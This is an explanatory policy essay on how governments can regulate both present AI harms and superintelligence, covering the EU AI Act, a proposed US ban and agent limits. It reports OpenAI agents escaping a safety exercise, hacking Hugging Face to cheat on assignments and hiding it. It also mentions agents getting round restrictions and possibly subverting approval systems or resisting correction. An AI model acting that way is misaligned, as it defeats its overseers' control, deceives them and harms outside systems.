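Governments have to make rules for AI without knowing whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty. Some critics think governments should largely ignore superintelligence for now, because AI systems already turn down job applicants unfairly and produce fake sexual images of real people. They argue that a parliament that debates machines that don't exist has less time for the people these systems are hurting. Many of these critics also suspect that AI companies encourage talk of superintelligence because it suits them. The two complaints need separate tests, since talk of superintelligence could crowd out other problems even if everyone who warns about it is sincere.

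### How talk of superintelligence might do harm

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debate handles risk, recounts that the editorial called stories about existential risk fearmongering and said only serious discussion of "actual risks" was constructive.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, made a fuller case in 2025. It argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for enormous amounts of computing, which only a handful of companies control. The promise also gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands", because AGI seems to be coming whatever they do. And it can justify almost any harm. Eric Schmidt, for instance, dismissed AI's effect on the climate, reasoning that people aren't organised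 to solve climate change anyway and so AGI has the best chance of solving it.

People with other kinds of expertise also lose influence. Nurses know how a hospital ward works, but a government that expects AGI to transform medicine soon may prefer to ask AI engineers.

AI Now also criticises people who fear AGI. It thinks their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt those systems and feeds the idea of an arms race with China. It also thinks the warnings reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down, which leaves out questions such as whether parents should have a say before a school uses face recognition on their children.

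These effects are plausible, but AI Now supports them mostly with examples and quotations, not measurements. Its main historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on AI, partly because it feared Japanese competition, and failed to achieve its own aims. That failure is a good reason to distrust grand promises, but it isn't evidence about warnings of extinction, which weren't among the reasons for the programme. AI Now also relied on the "shallowness" of the models of early 2025. This argument is much weaker now that a company can impress investors with a model that solves open problems in mathematics, without needing a myth.

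### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

Some critics go further and say that the companies warn about extinction to serve their own interests. Alexander replied to them in October 2026, after the companies' warnings had grown more dire and begun to include calls to slow AI down. One version of the accusation is that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, and another is that they want to distract people from complaints about plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is that they want rules only a few large, well-connected companies could meet. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, comes close to the advertising version in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, where he describes the alarm over Claude Mythos as free publicity for Anthropic's share sale.

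Alexander answers that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the large surveys are academics, and 72% of those who replied in 2024 wanted safety research to have higher priority. Two of the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so Alexander slightly overstates his independence, but Hinton resigned to speak out, which was unlikely to promote Google's products. Daniel Kokotajlo also risked losing $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

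The company leaders' fears also predate their companies. Dario Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity in 2013, before he worked in technology or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition under an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The story is equally good evidence that Amodei was sincere and that some of his colleagues had other priorities.

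Alexander also argues that such plots would be very stupid, because a company that convinces senators its product might kill everyone is at least as likely to get a ban as a favour. In September 2026, a senator proposed a ban.

All this makes a deliberate plot very unlikely. It does not undermine most of AI Now's case, however, because AI Now mainly describes effects that could occur even if every executive were sincere. An executive who sincerely fears superintelligence can also prefer the safety rules that happen to hurt competitors. The way to check for that is to ask who would bear the costs of each proposed rule.

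### Do extinction stories reduce concern about other harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

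Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

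The table shows how ratings from people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
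| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously, and most of the other ratings rose slightly or hardly moved. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in May, which the distraction claim predicts. It only just missed statistical significance, but it didn't recur in June. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the June result, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

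Worry about AI therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed quantity that people have to divide up. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further, concluding from Hoes and Gilardi's study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi claim less. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Their participants read five headlines once, so the study can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

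The experiments also didn't measure what politicians do. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about unfair hiring software, but a committee with 20 hours for AI must take any extra time for superintelligence from other AI topics, even if its members care about hiring software as much as before. Money and expert staff are also limited in the short run. Over several years, public alarm may persuade a government to provide more money and staff, which could help both causes.

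Warnings about extinction may also draw less attention away from present harms than critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

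### Europe's rules on uses and models

A law can avoid the argument over superintelligence by regulating what people use AI for. Much of the European Union's AI Act works this way. According to the European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, it prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also puts special duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. These rules apply whether the software is narrow or general, and however capable it is.

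Rules about uses suit harms that come from a known use. They work less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single use and may gain a dangerous skill that nobody asked for, as Mythos did. They also do little to stop criminals, who are already breaking the law.

The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Only companies that can afford very large training runs reach the threshold, so the extra duties fall on big developers, which counts against the idea that the rules are a plot to burden small competitors.

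Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Matching a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would then take about a ninth as many in 2026, so the new model would fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but it has to notice them first. A specialised tool for designing proteins would usually fall outside these rules because it isn't a general-purpose model.

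Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

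But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Meanwhile, in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the amendments delayed some requirements, including duties for high-risk uses, and simplified others for smaller organisations. In the same summer, Europe began to enforce its rules on general models and postponed some of its rules on present uses, as critics of superintelligence talk would expect.

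The stated reasons for the delay don't fit AI Now's explanation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the language around the amendments as "simplification", "burden reduction" and protecting Europe's competitiveness. She considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. The amendments also added a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, which is a present harm. AI Now could answer that governments worry so much about competitiveness because they believe in a race to AGI. That may be partly true, but it would make the hope of AGI responsible for the delay, whereas people who warn about AGI mostly want the race to slow down.

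### The Sanders and Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence itself. Sanders's Senate office announced their bill, which has not become law, on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement mentioned an attack in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

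In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. They also count a system as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

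The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up rules and a review process. The agency would look for dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or launching unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The law would not obviously benefit any AI company, so it is a poor example of regulatory capture.

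The first definition is far broader than the bill's title suggests, because a system that merely matches people is AGI, not superintelligence. The phrase "a broad range" might cover products that millions of people already use, since today's leading models match an average adult at many tasks. In November the magazine *Reason* argued that the ban would criminalise today's AI, partly because it also covers systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. A court would need to know which people the system has to match, and at how many tasks.

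The second definition is much closer to what worries people about superintelligence, and it would cover specialised systems as well as general ones. But it is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Inspectors would have to infer this from tests of hacking, planning and deception, and set a limit for each.

An earlier bill from Sanders, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, avoided these problems by regulating data centres. It would stop the construction of new ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That law would have to deal with jobs, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity, so the bill pursued both causes with one measure. The measure was blunt, because data centres also support hospital records and video calls.

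### Calling everything Super Intelligence

The American government has made this debate harder to follow. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so the new term also applies to spam filters and programs that recommend films.

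The order has little immediate legal effect because existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The president's science adviser also has to propose a new legal definition, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that he had 60 days to draft it. A definition that covers all AI would leave the law without a word for a system that far surpasses people, while one that covers only such a system would mean that federal agencies have been mislabelling all other AI.

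Agencies have mostly complied, but when the Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use the new term only for a model near or at "the high bar of super intelligence".

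Using the same word for different kinds of AI mainly damages public understanding. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while the White House has announced a Super Intelligence competition for children. A voter who hears about both could reasonably conclude that Sanders wants to ban chatbots, or that superintelligence already exists and is harmless.

The order also complicates the claim that companies and governments promote AI by frightening people. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to Uuk, yet his administration uses an extravagant name for ordinary software. The hype that AI Now complains about evidently doesn't depend on warnings of extinction.

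The White House also unveiled a voluntary agreement with AI companies on the day of the order. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could help with dangers from both narrow and general systems, but a company faces no fine for breaking a voluntary promise.

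### Can a government ban what doesn't exist?

Most safety rules assume that people can learn from accidents. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think this assumption fails there, because after the first serious loss of control nobody may be able to change anything. A ban that covered everyone would also remove one of the main reasons for rushing, since a company could stop without losing to its rivals. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, writing in the magazine *Persuasion*, has called for an international treaty along these lines.

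Kaplan's reply in the same magazine was subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." This is wrong as a general rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there, and many countries prohibit cloning human beings, which nobody is known to have done. Banning something is often easier before companies and armies depend on it.

Kaplan's more careful argument is that no test can separate superintelligence from today's systems, or research that leads to it from research that doesn't. Lawmakers can define a cloned human or an orbiting bomb in one sentence, but Sanders and Casar's summary shows how hard superintelligence is to define. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

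That doesn't follow, because laws often draw a somewhat arbitrary line through a gradual change. No particular speed makes driving dangerous, but speed limits still save lives. However, no instrument shows how close a model is to superintelligence, as a speedometer shows a driver's speed. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would at least cover an activity inspectors could observe. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the law would have to specify how much of the research AI may do.

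Kaplan also doubts that anyone could enforce Miotti's treaty by looking for large data centres on satellite images. Data centres also process shopping orders and stream films, and he compares the idea to assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. Satellite images can't show whether a company is training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors inside the building could learn much more, since the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips that a film service doesn't need. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with uranium enrichment plants, which can supply both power stations and bombs, and they deal with it by taking measurements inside the plants.

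He is more convincing when he lists the benefits a ban might block. An AI system that could design a deadly virus might also help to design a vaccine against it. He estimates that self-driving vehicles could prevent 80–90% of the harm from road accidents, which kill over a million people a year. But self-driving cars are narrow AI, so they would not be covered by a ban on systems that could overthrow a government, or by a well-written ban on general systems. His example is therefore a better argument for distinguishing narrow from general AI in law than for having no ban.

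Kaplan's account of the Hugging Face attack also looks too reassuring. The day after the news broke, he wrote that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the program to look for ways to attack, and that it then "dutifully reported its results". That account doesn't fit with the attempts at concealment that Axios describes.

Kaplan does want regulation, mainly of what people may do with AI. But he also says that independent experts should monitor, test and approve "at least the more powerful" systems. That would require deciding which systems count as more powerful, so his proposal partly shares the problem of definition that he raises against a ban. In practice, his position is closer to the European law than to leaving companies unregulated.

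### Resilience and limits on agents

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who regard AI as normal technology, oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because they expect the knowledge to spread anyway. They also warn that if the world depends on a few companies' models, one flaw or reckless owner could do damage everywhere. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever AI turns out to be capable of.

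They argue that the model is often the wrong place for a defence. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but the recipient's email system can check the sender and the links. They also want governments to hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers, collect reports of incidents and pay for better defences.

The emergency repairs to PHP in October are a fair example of resilience. But resilience also depends on people, and VulnCheck found that very few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had been marked as fixed.

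Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. It could also reduce some unprecedented dangers, since an escaped AI system would spread less easily among secure computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's policy relies on having time to adapt. If progress is much faster than they expect, society may face systems it has not prepared for. Someone who sees even a 10% chance of that has reason to want tests and limits on the most capable models as well as resilience.

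Luuk proposes limiting what AI systems are allowed to do and know, however intelligent they are. For example, an agent that reconciles a company's accounts might be allowed to read them but not make payments. In one of Luuk's simulations of purely digital work, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the 100 possible steps needed slow official approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast. Approval slowed both agents, but it slowed the superintelligent one by a larger proportion because it had wasted very little time before.

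This is a sensible precaution with today's agents, many of whose misdeeds in 2026 involved getting round restrictions. But the simulation assumes that the approvals hold, and those misdeeds suggest that a real agent might hack the approval system or persuade the person in charge of it. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove approvals, which slow work down. The law might therefore have to require them for the riskiest actions, such as moving large sums or operating laboratory equipment.

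### Measures for narrow and general dangers

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would help in four cases.

| Measure | Unfair hiring software | Specialised tool helps an expert design a pathogen | General-purpose model helps criminals hack | General agent resists correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses | A lot | A little | A little | A little |
| Tests and safeguards for large general-purpose models | A little | Hardly at all | A lot | Somewhat |
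| Legal limits on what agents may do | A little | Somewhat | A little | Somewhat |
| Resilience | A little | A lot | A lot | Somewhat |
| Incident reports and expert inspectors | A lot | Somewhat | A lot | A lot |
| Ban on superintelligence | Not at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | A lot, if countries enforce it |

Resilience helps against a new pathogen because some of its defences, such as vaccine factories and good ventilation, don't depend on how the pathogen was designed. Companies that make DNA to order can also check their customers' orders, though a completely new design might get past them. The ban has the most uneven effects. It might prevent the worst case in the last column, but it would do nothing for someone who has just lost a job to a faulty program.

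Incident reports and inspectors would help in every column. An inspector with access to a company's records can look for both biased decisions and agents that disobey. But these jobs need different skills, and an office of 36 people can't do both thoroughly. The two concerns compete most directly for trained staff, and a government can ease that competition by hiring more.

Some conflicts can't be settled with money. A company can reduce the risk of biological attacks by reading its customers' conversations with a chatbot, but this seriously intrudes on the privacy of customers who pose no threat. Keeping the most capable models from the public makes them harder to misuse but gives more power to the companies that own them. Releasing them freely reduces that power and makes misuse easier. Outside researchers can examine a published model for bias, but its developer can't take it back if someone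 later discovers that it is good at making weapons.

Governments will have to decide such cases one at a time, and the right answer may depend on the system. The argument for restricting a model is much stronger if it can take over computer networks than if it can only translate. Rules that centre entirely on present uses would miss that difference. Mythos was already good at hacking in April 2026, so rules that centre entirely on superintelligence would come too late for it. A government with limited staff could reasonably start with inspectors, incident reports and limits on AI agents, since it would need them even if superintelligence never came.
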